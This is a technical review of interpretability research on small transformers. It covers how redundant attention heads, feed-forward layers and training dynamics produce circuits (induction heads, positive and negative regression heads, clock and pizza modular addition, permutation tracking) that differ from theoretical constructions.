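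| Removed first-layer heads | Accuracy with attention held fixed | Accuracy with values held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2, 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads are used for matching, as in the construction. The other five heads contribute almost nothing to matching, but the model can't copy labels properly without them. The construction has no such role for first-layer heads, because its induction head copies a label directly from the original stream, without using the first layer's output.

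Removing all eight first-layer heads, with attention held fixed, gives 55 percent, compared with 34 percent when only the five heads that aren't previous-token heads are removed. The previous-token heads therefore seem to interfere with copying, probably because they write image information into the same 64-dimensional stream that holds the label. The other five heads may partly correct for this. A disentangled transformer can't have this problem, since each head's output gets its own slots.

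The experimenters also tested individual paths by keeping one head in each layer, with the second layer's values held fixed. Six paths stood out:

- First-layer Head 1 to second-layer Head 3
- First-layer Head 2 to second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3
- First-layer Head 5 to second-layer Heads 1 and 3

The best connection, from Head 2 to Head 3, reached 90 percent. The heads are connected many-to-many, so they don't split into separate copies of the two-head circuit. Removing first-layer heads one at a time also hides this, because only the removal of Head 2 had a strong effect.

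They compared these results with a score that researchers can compute from the weights alone. For the output matrix $W_O$ of a first-layer head and the key matrix $W_K$ of a second-layer head, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_K W_O\rVert}{\lVert W_K\rVert\,\lVert W_O\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the second head reads from the directions that the first one writes to. It picked out the strongest connections but was much noisier than the ablations. One likely reason is that it counts all directions equally, including those that the model's actual inputs hardly use. This is awkward for anyone comparing weights with a theorem, because even the simple question of which heads are connected was hard to answer from the weights.

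### Why spare heads speed up training

The model can learn the task without spare heads. The researchers retrained it once for each of its eight second-layer heads, with only that head active in the layer from the start. Every version reached near-perfect training accuracy, but somewhat later than the full model.

A simple explanation is that the heads start from different random weights, so a model with more heads is more likely to have one that starts with weights that let it learn quickly. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and was also the first to emerge in the full model.

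The race between heads can't fully explain how fast the full model learned, because it learned faster than Head 3 did alone. When the experimenters trained Head 3 with any one other head, the loss curve came close to the full model's. A slower head can't speed up learning by winning the race, so the heads must speed up each other's learning.

They could do so through the first layer. Suppose a shared previous-token head has strength $a$, each of $n$ induction heads has strength $b$, and the benefit to the model is proportional to $nab$. Early in training, the gradients then give

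$$\frac{da}{dt} = nb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a$$

In this toy calculation, both strengths grow like $e^{\sqrt{n}\,t}$ with $n$ induction heads, because the previous-token head gets a learning signal from every induction head. Eight induction heads would therefore shorten the initial plateau by a factor of about 2.8. The calculation is right that more heads shorten the plateau, but it overestimates the effect, since the single-head runs were only slightly slower and two heads already gave most of the benefit.

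The order in which heads emerge is also hard to predict. Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was the third slowest when trained alone. A proof for one head per layer could correctly describe the circuit that eventually forms and still be wrong about the timing. It also can't predict which of several heads will be part of the circuit.

### A critical head with low induction strength

A head can also be essential without behaving like an induction head. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer on ranked images. The context lists pairs of neighboring images from a hidden ranking and labels each pair $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which image ranks higher. In training, the query repeats one of these pairs, so the model only needs to find the matching pair and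 copy its label. The model learned previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

Removing second-layer heads one at a time had little effect, except for Head 4, whose removal badly hurt performance. Head 4 had low induction strength. When only Head 4 and one other head remained, performance rose with the other head's induction strength.

Geerts and colleagues suggest that Head 4 routes essential information while the other heads do the matching. If they mean that Head 4 passes information to the induction heads, that can't be right, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. The layer is followed only by a linear readout that produces one number, whose sign is the answer, so Head 4 can affect the answer only through what it adds to that number.

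Head 4 might add a constant correction. Suppose the induction heads contribute 3 when the right label is $+1$ and 1 when it is $-1$, and Head 4 always adds $-2$. The totals are then $+1$ and $-1$, which match the labels. Without Head 4, the model would answer $+1$ every time, even though Head 4 does no matching. The researchers removed heads by setting their output to zero, which would also delete such a constant. Replacing Head 4's output with its average would show whether only the constant matters.

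The ablation result also comes from a single training run, although the behavioral results were repeated over ten seeds. A figure caption has head 0 where the text has Head 4. The ablation is still a useful counterexample to the idea that induction strength measures a head's importance.

### An induction circuit that runs through a feed-forward layer

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer, with a feed-forward layer after each attention layer, on Markov chains with ten symbols. Under conditions that favor estimating the transitions from the context, the two attention layers learned the attention patterns of a previous-token head and an induction head. These patterns match the construction, but information flows through the model differently.

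To trace this circuit, Gibson and colleagues took each connection between the model's components, replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. The second attention layer's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first feed-forward layer, whereas in the construction they come directly from the token vectors and the previous-token head. They point out that an induction head doesn't need its inputs to pass through the feed-forward layer. With minor alterations to the traced circuits, models restricted to those connections kept much of their performance.

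This is a match in roles, and it would look like a clean match to an experimenter who examined only attention patterns. But most of the theorems have no feed-forward layer, and in the theorem by Chen and colleagues that has one, the layer selects which recent symbols to compare. A nonlinear layer in the middle of the circuit also prevents the exact translation of weights into tables that works for attention-only models.

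### One second layer, two strategies

The same heads can also serve different strategies at different times. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the eight-head experiments, trains a model on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, each of which keeps the same label throughout training. The context always includes a labelled image from the query's class, so the model can either look the label up in the context or recall it from training.

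The model first used the induction circuit. Later in training, it shifted to a hybrid strategy that needs both memorization and context. Having memorized which label belongs to the query, the model finds that label in the context and copies it, regardless of which image the label follows.

Swapping the labels distinguishes the two strategies. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and character Y had label 25. The test context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then shows X again. The induction circuit outputs 25, while the hybrid strategy outputs 24. During training, the model shifted from 25 to 24, with a long period in which both strategies were present.

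The late model had hardly memorized the labels in the usual sense. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, its accuracy was only 0.08 percent when the correct label was missing from the context, compared with 0.008 percent for random guessing.

#### What changes in the first layer

Singh and colleagues found that the switch happens almost entirely in the first layer. During the induction phase, first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the image before it, but later they attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe the heads then convert the label into something like a typical image of its class, which would let the second layer keep comparing images with the query. The researchers couldn't confirm this conversion directly, but two swapping experiments support the idea that the second layer keeps its function.

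The researchers combined the first layer from each training checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. After the initial plateau, these hybrids behaved much like the original model at each checkpoint, including during the induction phase. So the final second layer, which is normally used for the memory strategy, can still run the induction circuit. When they instead kept the first layer from a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the model's behavior stopped changing.

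They also measured how the late second layer depends on the first, using sequences that only the memory strategy can solve. Each test removed the first layer's contribution from one of the second layer's three inputs and left the other two unchanged.

| Input without the first layer's contribution | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |
| Queries | 95.4% |

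The result for keys fits the proposed conversion, because a key at a label's position has to resemble an image. The query already comes from an image, so it needs little conversion. The drop for values departs from the construction in the same way as the earlier eight-head model, where the first layer also contributed to copying.

The two-layer model's dependence on its first layer is surprising because a one-layer model can learn the memory strategy just as well. The two-layer model apparently uses the first layer because its second layer is set up for input in the format that an induction circuit provides.

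The second-layer weights stay nearly the same while the strategy changes, so a good match between those weights and a constructed induction head wouldn't show that the model is doing induction.

#### How the strategies help and hinder each other

When Singh and colleagues trained a model from scratch on data that only induction can solve, it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they copied in the second layer and output weights from the end of the mixed-data run and held them fixed. The shared second layer may explain why induction emerged quickly on the mixed data, where the model didn't strictly need it.

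Those copied weights had been through an induction phase, which could explain why they were useful. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with second layers from a model trained only on data suited to the memory strategy. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still allowed induction to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. The two strategies can share a second layer, but a layer trained only for memory eventually becomes too specialized to support induction.

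Blocking induction by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token had little effect on when the memory strategy developed.

Another experiment shows redundancy during training. In the main run, three first-layer heads (1, 4 and 7) served as previous-token heads, and removing them from the trained model at the height of the induction phase eliminated induction. But when the researchers disabled the same heads from the start of training, induction still emerged, only slightly later. Ablating heads after training can therefore show which ones the finished model depends on, but not whether training needed them.

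To describe this mixture of sharing and competition, Singh and colleagues use a toy loss with four vectors:

$$\Big(\lVert a^* b^* c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\Big)\,\lVert d^* b^* c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Here $abc$ stands for the table of all products of one entry from each vector, and stars mark the correct values. The vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer, $a$ represents the first layer's induction role, and $d$ represents its memory role. The last term penalizes having both roles at once. The constant $\varepsilon$ makes induction slightly worse in the long run. The vector $d$ learns more slowly because it has 160 entries while the others have 20.

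Gradient descent on this loss first learns $a$, $b$ and $c$, then slowly replaces $a$ with $d$. The researchers built the toy model to reproduce the fading of induction, so this result is weak evidence. The model's prediction that induction should persist if $\varepsilon$ is zero is more useful.

In the original data, the query and the matching context image are different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, induction lasted for the rest of training. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, although induction hadn't fully faded in that model with the original data either.

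These results depend on both the architecture and the data. With two other common ways of encoding positions, the two-layer model never developed induction on this data. Induction also didn't emerge with 1,600 classes and only five drawings of each. A theorem about convergence to the induction circuit may not apply to data that allow another strategy. Even where the circuit forms, whether an experimenter finds it can depend on when in training they look.

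### Preliminary evidence for superposition

The late model has to store 12,800 associations between characters and labels in eight second-layer heads, each with only eight dimensions. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store them in superposition, with each association spread over several heads and each head helping to store many associations.

The first piece of evidence is that the heads look alike on average, but two heads can attend very differently on the same sequence. Second, the heads' average attention to the correct label levels off at about 0.8 instead of approaching 1. Third, sharpening a head's attention, by making the softmax put more weight on the highest score, improves the head when it works alone. But when all the heads are active, sharpening one of them often makes the whole model worse.

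This differs from the earlier image task, where each extra head helped. It suggests that the heads' imperfect attention is part of a joint solution in which one head's errors offset another's, though Singh and colleagues call this somewhat speculative. The experiment doesn't identify which associations each head stores, and heads could also depend on each other because training tuned their relative strengths together, without any superposition.

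A more direct test would remove each head in turn and record accuracy for every character class. If each association is stored in one head, each removal should affect a separate set of classes. If the associations are in superposition, the affected sets should overlap heavily, and removing two heads together should change accuracy in ways that can't be predicted from removing each one alone.

### Positive and negative heads

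Some mixing of heads follows from theory, and there is a hint of it in the eight-head experiments. When the experimenters forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, the model still learned the task by copying both labels from the context and then subtracting the wrong one. Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without forcing when the task had only two labels.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, explain a similar pairing in a different task. Each sequence has $n$ examples of an input vector $x_i$ and an output $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i + \text{noise}$, with a new coefficient vector $\beta$ for each sequence. The model predicts the output for a new input $x_q$. It has a single attention layer, so there is no previous-token head and no induction circuit.

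They trained these models from ordinary random weights, and every head reduced to two numbers. One, $\omega_h$, scales the attention scores, and the other, $\mu_h$, scales what the head adds to the prediction:

$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{\omega_h x_i\cdot x_q}}{\sum_i e^{\omega_h x_i\cdot x_q}}$$

A positive head has $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ above zero. It attends to examples similar to the query and adds their outputs. A negative head has both below zero, so it attends to dissimilar examples and subtracts their outputs.

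The reason for pairing them becomes clear when $\omega_h$ is small. Writing $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages over the examples, a head then contributes approximately

$$\mu_h\,\bar y + \frac{\mu_h\omega_h}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x_q$$

The first term doesn't depend on the query and only adds error, while the second is useful. A negative head with the opposite values cancels the first term and doubles the second. Together, the two heads carry out one step of gradient descent on the regression problem in the context, without changing the model's weights.

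With five-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, a trained two-head model had $|\omega| = 0.127$ and $|\mu| = 3.50$. Its effective step size, $2|\omega\mu| = 0.887$, is close to the theoretical optimum of 0.879. This agreement is better evidence for the explanation than the matching signs are, because the researchers had already seen the signs when they developed it. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with other functions gave step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01, so the match isn't always that close.

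#### Why training produces the pairs

He and colleagues derive an approximate loss for heads of this two-number form. Near the start of training, gradient descent on it changes the numbers roughly as follows:

$$\Delta\mu_h \propto C\,\omega_h - \frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_k \mu_k, \qquad \Delta\omega_h \propto C\,\mu_h$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $C$ stays positive until the step size reaches its target. The terms with $C$ pull each head's two numbers toward the same sign. The sum over heads pushes all the $\mu_k$ down if their total is positive and up if it is negative, so the total goes to zero. A model with more than one active head therefore ends up with heads of both signs. Later in training, smaller terms in the loss make the sizes of the $\omega_h$ equal.

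Once those sizes are equal, the prediction depends only on the total $\mu$ of the positive heads and the total of the negative heads, so any split within a group works equally well. In one four-head model, one head was positive, two shared the negative role and the fourth shrank to zero. The model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the two-head model.

This theory predicts a family of equivalent weights instead of a single setting, which is a sensible way to handle interchangeable heads. Such heads made convergence hard to prove when a Markov chain has several parents. But the calculation starts from the two-number form, which He and colleagues took from the trained weights.

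Ablating a paired head has a very different effect from ablating a redundant one. The approximate loss gives a squared error of about 0.22 for the two-head model and about 0.38 for a model trained with a single head. Removing one head from the two-head model raises its error to about 0.78, because the useless first term no longer cancels. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.1. Ablation therefore overstates how much a model needs a second head to do the task tolerably well.

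#### Three heads for two tasks

Attention heads start to mix tasks when a model has more tasks than pairs of heads. He and colleagues trained models to predict two outputs from six input features. The first output depends on features 1 to 4 and the second on features 3 to 6. With four heads, the model used a separate pair for each task, one positive and one negative. With two heads, it used the same pair for both tasks and couldn't give each task its own set of features.

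The three-head model shared its heads between the two tasks. Head 1 was negative and Head 2 positive for both tasks, while Head 3 was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The following numbers are simpler than the learned ones but have the same structure.

| Head | $\omega$ on features 1–2 | $\omega$ on features 3–4 | $\omega$ on features 5–6 | $\mu$ for task 1 | $\mu$ for task 2 |
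|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10/3 | −20/3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20/3 | 10/3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −10/3 | 10/3 |

The $\mu$ values for each task add up to zero, so the average outputs cancel. To find how strongly a task uses a group of features, multiply $\omega$ by $\mu$ for each head and add the results. For task 1, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{features 1–2:}\quad & 0 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1\\
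\text{features 3–4:}\quad & \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 + 0 = 1\\
\text{features 5–6:}\quad & \tfrac13 + 0 - \tfrac13 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

For task 2, the same calculation gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{features 1–2:}\quad & 0 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0\\
\text{features 3–4:}\quad & \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 + 0 = 1\\
\text{features 5–6:}\quad & \tfrac23 + 0 + \tfrac13 = 1
\end{aligned}$$

Each task uses exactly its own four features, although no head is dedicated to either task. Head 3 helps task 1 with features 1 and 2 and cancels the unwanted influence of features 5 and 6. For task 2, it helps with features 5 and 6 and cancels the influence of features 1 and 2.

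The same algebra limits how many tasks can share the heads. Each task needs its own list of $\mu$ values, one per head, that adds up to zero. With $H$ heads, only $H-1$ such lists are independent, so handling two tasks with different features takes three heads. If $\omega$ is small enough, $H$ heads can handle up to $H-1$ such tasks, compared with $H/2$ if each task uses a separate pair.

A model with four heads probably still tends to form separate pairs because a positive and a negative head of equal size also cancel the next-largest error terms, which three shared heads generally don't.

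The theory is less complete here than for a single task. He and colleagues checked that the learned weights satisfy these conditions, but they didn't derive how training reaches them, and the pattern varied between runs. The conditions are still a usable prediction because they apply to sums over heads and don't depend on which head has which role.

Ablating one head at a time would again be misleading. Without Head 3, task 1 would use features 1 and 2 at two thirds of the right strength and features 5 and 6, which it should ignore, at one third. The average outputs would no longer cancel in either task. An experimenter would correctly conclude that Head 3 matters for both tasks, but couldn't tell from the drop in accuracy that it has opposite roles in them.

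## Different circuits that reach the same loss

A model with spare heads can fill the same role in the induction circuit several times, and a model with a spare layer can place the whole circuit in different layers. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on lists of symbol pairs, a task that needs only two layers. Any two of the three layers can hold the circuit, and all three versions give the same answers and therefore have the same loss.

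### Three places for one circuit

| Layers | Attends to the previous token | Finds the match | Output copies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Layer 1 ($\alpha$) | Layer 2, using what layer 1 fetched ($\beta$) | Layer 2 ($\gamma$) |
| 1 and 3 | Layer 1 ($\alpha$) | Layer 3, using what layer 1 fetched ($\beta'$) | Layer 3 ($\gamma'$) |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 2 ($\alpha'$) | Layer 3, using what layer 2 fetched ($\beta''$) | Layer 3 ($\gamma'$) |

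Each Greek letter is the strength of one part of a circuit, and seven of these numbers describe all three circuits. To find out how the starting values determine which circuit wins, the researchers trained models from several thousand seeds. For each seed, they drew starting values for $\beta$ and $\beta''$ between 0 and 0.6 and set the other five numbers to zero. Training stopped once the loss fell below 0.5, or after 12,000 steps. They then rebuilt each trained model three times, each time keeping only the numbers for a different circuit. The circuit with the lowest loss on a fixed batch counted as the winner.

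Which circuit a model learns depends only partly on how large that circuit's own numbers are at the start. The model tends to learn the circuit in layers 2 and 3 when $\beta''$, one of that circuit's numbers, starts large. Learning the circuit in layers 1 and 2 requires a large starting value for its own $\beta$, but also for $\beta''$. The model learns the circuit in layers 1 and 3 for some starting values, even though all three of that circuit's numbers start at zero in every run. A larger starting $\beta$ seems to make this more likely, although the circuit doesn't use $\beta$.

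Musat and colleagues attribute this to cooperation and competition. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 share $\alpha$ and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same layers for different purposes. For example, it needs the second head to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that head to do the matching. A large $\beta''$ may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

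This account is plausible, and the training curves from 12 seeds seem to fit it, but nobody has tested it by intervention. An experimenter could hold $\alpha'$ at zero throughout training, so that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 can't form. If the account is right, a large $\beta''$ should then no longer help the circuit in layers 1 and 2.

The label "winner" also leaves out some detail. The boundary between the two cooperating circuits is blurred, perhaps because many models near it contain both, and the label goes to the one with the lowest loss even if the other is almost as strong. The scan finds the circuit that first reaches a loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61 percent for the right answer, so a second circuit could still join later.

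This model keeps the theory's simplifications, including the frozen value maps, and the researchers removed everything except the seven numbers after every training step. The scan therefore shows that the theory's equations can lead to different circuits from different starting points, but not how often an ordinary three-layer transformer ends up with each one.

In the same paper, five-layer models learned chained lookups without the restriction to a few numbers. Two of them differed in what they compared as well as in which layers they used. One used layers 1, 3 and 4 and did part of the lookup by comparing positions, while the other used layers 1, 2 and 3 and compared symbols throughout. Their accuracies were similar, at 94 and 91 percent.

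### Bracket languages and the balance condition

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies a task with a much larger range of solutions. The sequences consist of several types of brackets, nested up to a maximum depth. Brackets must close in the right order, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and a transformer could imitate it with a head that attends to the top of the stack. Earlier researchers had constructed such heads and reported finding them in trained models.

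Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this attention pattern. They assume that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Let $o$ be this output for an opening bracket, $c$ the output for its matching closing bracket, and $q$ and $q'$ the outputs for any two closing brackets that could be the current token. The second layer must satisfy the balance condition

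$$(o-c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(q-q') = 0$$

The difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must be the same whichever closing bracket is the current token.

Matched brackets are irrelevant to what comes next, so their contributions have to cancel. Softmax turns a fixed gap in scores into a fixed ratio of attention weights. If an opening bracket always gets twice the attention of its partner, the pair cancels when the closing bracket's value vector is minus two times the opening bracket's. If the ratio depended on the current token, no fixed pair of value vectors could cancel every time.

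Perfectly even attention also satisfies the condition, with a ratio of one. In the sequence "([]" with a start symbol in front, the square brackets cancel, leaving only the start symbol and the round bracket at depth 1. The feed-forward part of the layer can then determine that the next closing bracket must be round. When several brackets are unmatched, their depths keep them distinguishable. The attention pattern doesn't show a stack, because the parsing happens in the value vectors and the feed-forward part.

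The proof that balance is necessary repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a sequence. If the pair doesn't cancel, its contribution grows with each copy until everything else is negligible after normalization, and the model can't identify the unmatched bracket. This argument requires the model to predict optimally at every length. Conversely, balance is sufficient if the model's first-layer outputs are linearly independent and its second layer has a large enough feed-forward network.

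A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal. In such a model, a matched pair in a sequence of length $N$ can contribute at most about $1/N$ of a reference contribution from a whole short sequence. For the grammar in the experiments, with two bracket types and depth up to four, the theorem applies only to sequences of at least 33 symbols and requires a loss below about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. The training sequences were shorter than 28 symbols, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trained models, although the cancellation argument may still describe what a good model has to do.

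In the experiments, two-layer models with one head per layer predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy. Most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. Wen and colleagues compared the second-layer patterns of 40 seeds on the same sequence, using the sum of squared differences between the attention weights:

| Model | Average difference between seeds |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
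| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard models' attention patterns differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. A change of coordinates can't explain this, because rotating the residual stream leaves every attention weight unchanged. The restricted models were far more alike, although the balance condition also allows them many patterns. Much of the variety in the standard models therefore probably depends on what the first layer passes on. So a theorem about a model with a fixed first layer could predict a consistency in the second layer that disappears once both layers train freely.

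### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, the model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$, just as three hours after ten is one on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar transformers solve this task with different operations. They used $p = 59$ throughout.

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle,

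$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. A model usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an ordinary one-layer transformer, multiplies the coordinates of the two points. The addition formulas for sine and cosine combine these products into the point at angle $w(a+b)$. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct remainder.

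The pizza algorithm avoids multiplying the inputs. It averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies at half the required angle or directly opposite it, so doubling its angle gives the right answer in both cases. A feed-forward layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The approximation is rough. At 22.5 degrees, for example, the two expressions are 0.54 and 0.71. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this does not show how the trained layer doubles the angle.

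The pizza's scores are

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor makes the scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, numbers four hours apart get scores half as large as two equal numbers. Opposite pairs, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, get no signal because they all have the same midpoint, the center of the circle. The model needs other circles to cover these pairs.

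Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart. They also compared the gradients with respect to the two inputs, which should be the same if the model averages the inputs. The comparison below is between a model with constant, even attention and one with ordinary attention.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
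| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs equally far apart, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was kept, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the pizza algorithm, because the two formulas differ only in the factor that distinguishes the algorithms.

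Which circuit a model learns depends partly on its architecture. The researchers mixed constant and learned attention, and models switched from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider models switched at a higher share. Part of this contrast was built in, because a model with constant attention can't use attention to multiply its inputs.

Neither algorithm accounts for most of the runs. By the researchers' criterion, only 34 percent of the successful one-layer models and between 6 and 12 percent of the successful deeper models had circular embeddings. The others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those models' algorithms for later study.

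### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza implement the same algorithm. They compare this to two programmers writing the same standard search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a large modular problem into smaller ones. To find a number modulo 15, for example, it is enough to know its remainders modulo 3 and 5. If these are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number from 0 to 14 belongs to both sets.

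A prime such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so a network working modulo 59 can only approximate cosets. For example, a neuron working modulo 11 might follow the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 4x/11)$. Adding 3 to $x$ increases $4x$ by 12, which is one more than a full turn of 11, so numbers three apart get similar values. The neuron is positive for 5, 8, 0, 3 and 6, which are consecutive steps of 3. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency adds support to sets like this one, and the correct answer is the only number that gets full support from every frequency.

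This view predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the score for each answer is a sum of cosines with $m$ random frequencies, the required $m$ grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $p$. For $p = 59$, the theorem implies that five frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a 90 percent chance of leading every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. In experiments with different moduli, the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simple feed-forward networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. Reordering the numbers by the right step size also made individual neurons from all three kinds of network look alike.

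*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in geometric terms. If two numbers are each represented as a point on a circle, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and their sum is a point on a single circle. The hypothesis is that all these architectures compute the same map from torus to circle through different intermediate steps.

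The higher-level description is useful, but some of the agreement comes from the task. Any network that puts its inputs on circles and reads its answer from a circle has to compute this map to add correctly. The logarithmic number of frequencies is better evidence, because correct addition alone doesn't require it. It's less clear how well the description covers the noncircular models. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of those embeddings may be blends of several frequencies, but a straight line would be harder to reconcile with the description.

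The clock and pizza circuits still differ at a lower level under this unification. The clock multiplies its inputs, while the pizza averages them and produces scores that depend on the distance between them. A convergence theorem that predicted the clock's weights would therefore fail for a pizza model, even if both circuits are instances of the same abstract algorithm, but a theorem that predicted only approximate cosets could hold for both.

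### Two ways to track a permutation

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a split that is harder to unify. Their models read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and predict the objects' order after each rearrangement. The study mainly used a 160-million-weight version of Pythia, an open family of language models. This model is far larger than the toy models, but the task is just as controlled.

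Some of the models used an associative algorithm, which combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100. The algorithm closely resembles constructions that theorists had already written down.

Other models used a parity shortcut. Every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and the parity of the whole sequence depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains. A model can count these with early-layer heads that attend to them. Parity rules out half the orders, which leaves 3 of 6 for three objects or 60 of 120 for five. The model then works out the rest with an associative procedure. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this combined algorithm, so a comparison with the known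 constructions alone would have missed it.

To identify the mechanism, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. In an associative model, information about the first rearrangement moves exponentially further along the sequence with each layer, so they had to restore exponentially more positions in deeper layers to recover the original answer. In the parity models, restoring too few positions in the middle layers gave answers with the wrong parity.

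Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the model's activations. The probes could read parity from intermediate layers of the parity models, but in the associative models they could read it only at the last layer or not at all. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect what a linear probe can read, so these models differ in more than their coordinates. Li and colleagues point out that such signatures are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

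Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which mechanism a model learned. Across many runs, the architecture and the starting weights mattered most, and model size mattered little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity shortcut. Pythia models pretrained on text tended toward the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights tended toward the parity shortcut. The choice of a first training task could also steer the outcome. Models trained first on parity learned the parity shortcut, and models first trained from scratch to predict the next symbol in sequences of related symbols always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random symbols had no such effect.

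### The case for a shared core

Schiffman (2026) argues in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that much of the apparent variety comes from studying details specific to one set of weights. Training selects for behavior, and many settings of the weights produce the same behavior, so Schiffman recommends looking for what those settings have in common.

For linear systems, this idea has an exact form. Suppose a system updates its hidden state with a matrix $A$, takes in inputs through $B$ and produces outputs through $C$. For any invertible matrix $V$, the system

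$$(VAV^{-1},\ VB,\ CV^{-1})$$

behaves identically, although all three matrices may look completely different. Conversely, any two smallest possible systems with the same behavior are related in this way. Transformers aren't linear, so Schiffman can't rely on the theorem and tests the idea empirically.

The method identifies directions in a layer's activations that vary a lot and also strongly affect the output. These directions form a small subspace called an algorithmic core. Keeping only the core must preserve accuracy, and removing it must reduce accuracy to chance.

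Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional residual streams on a Markov chain with four states. The chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one. Each model had a three-dimensional core. The full model and the core alone both reached 74.8 percent accuracy, close to the best possible 75 percent. Without the core, accuracy was about 25 percent.

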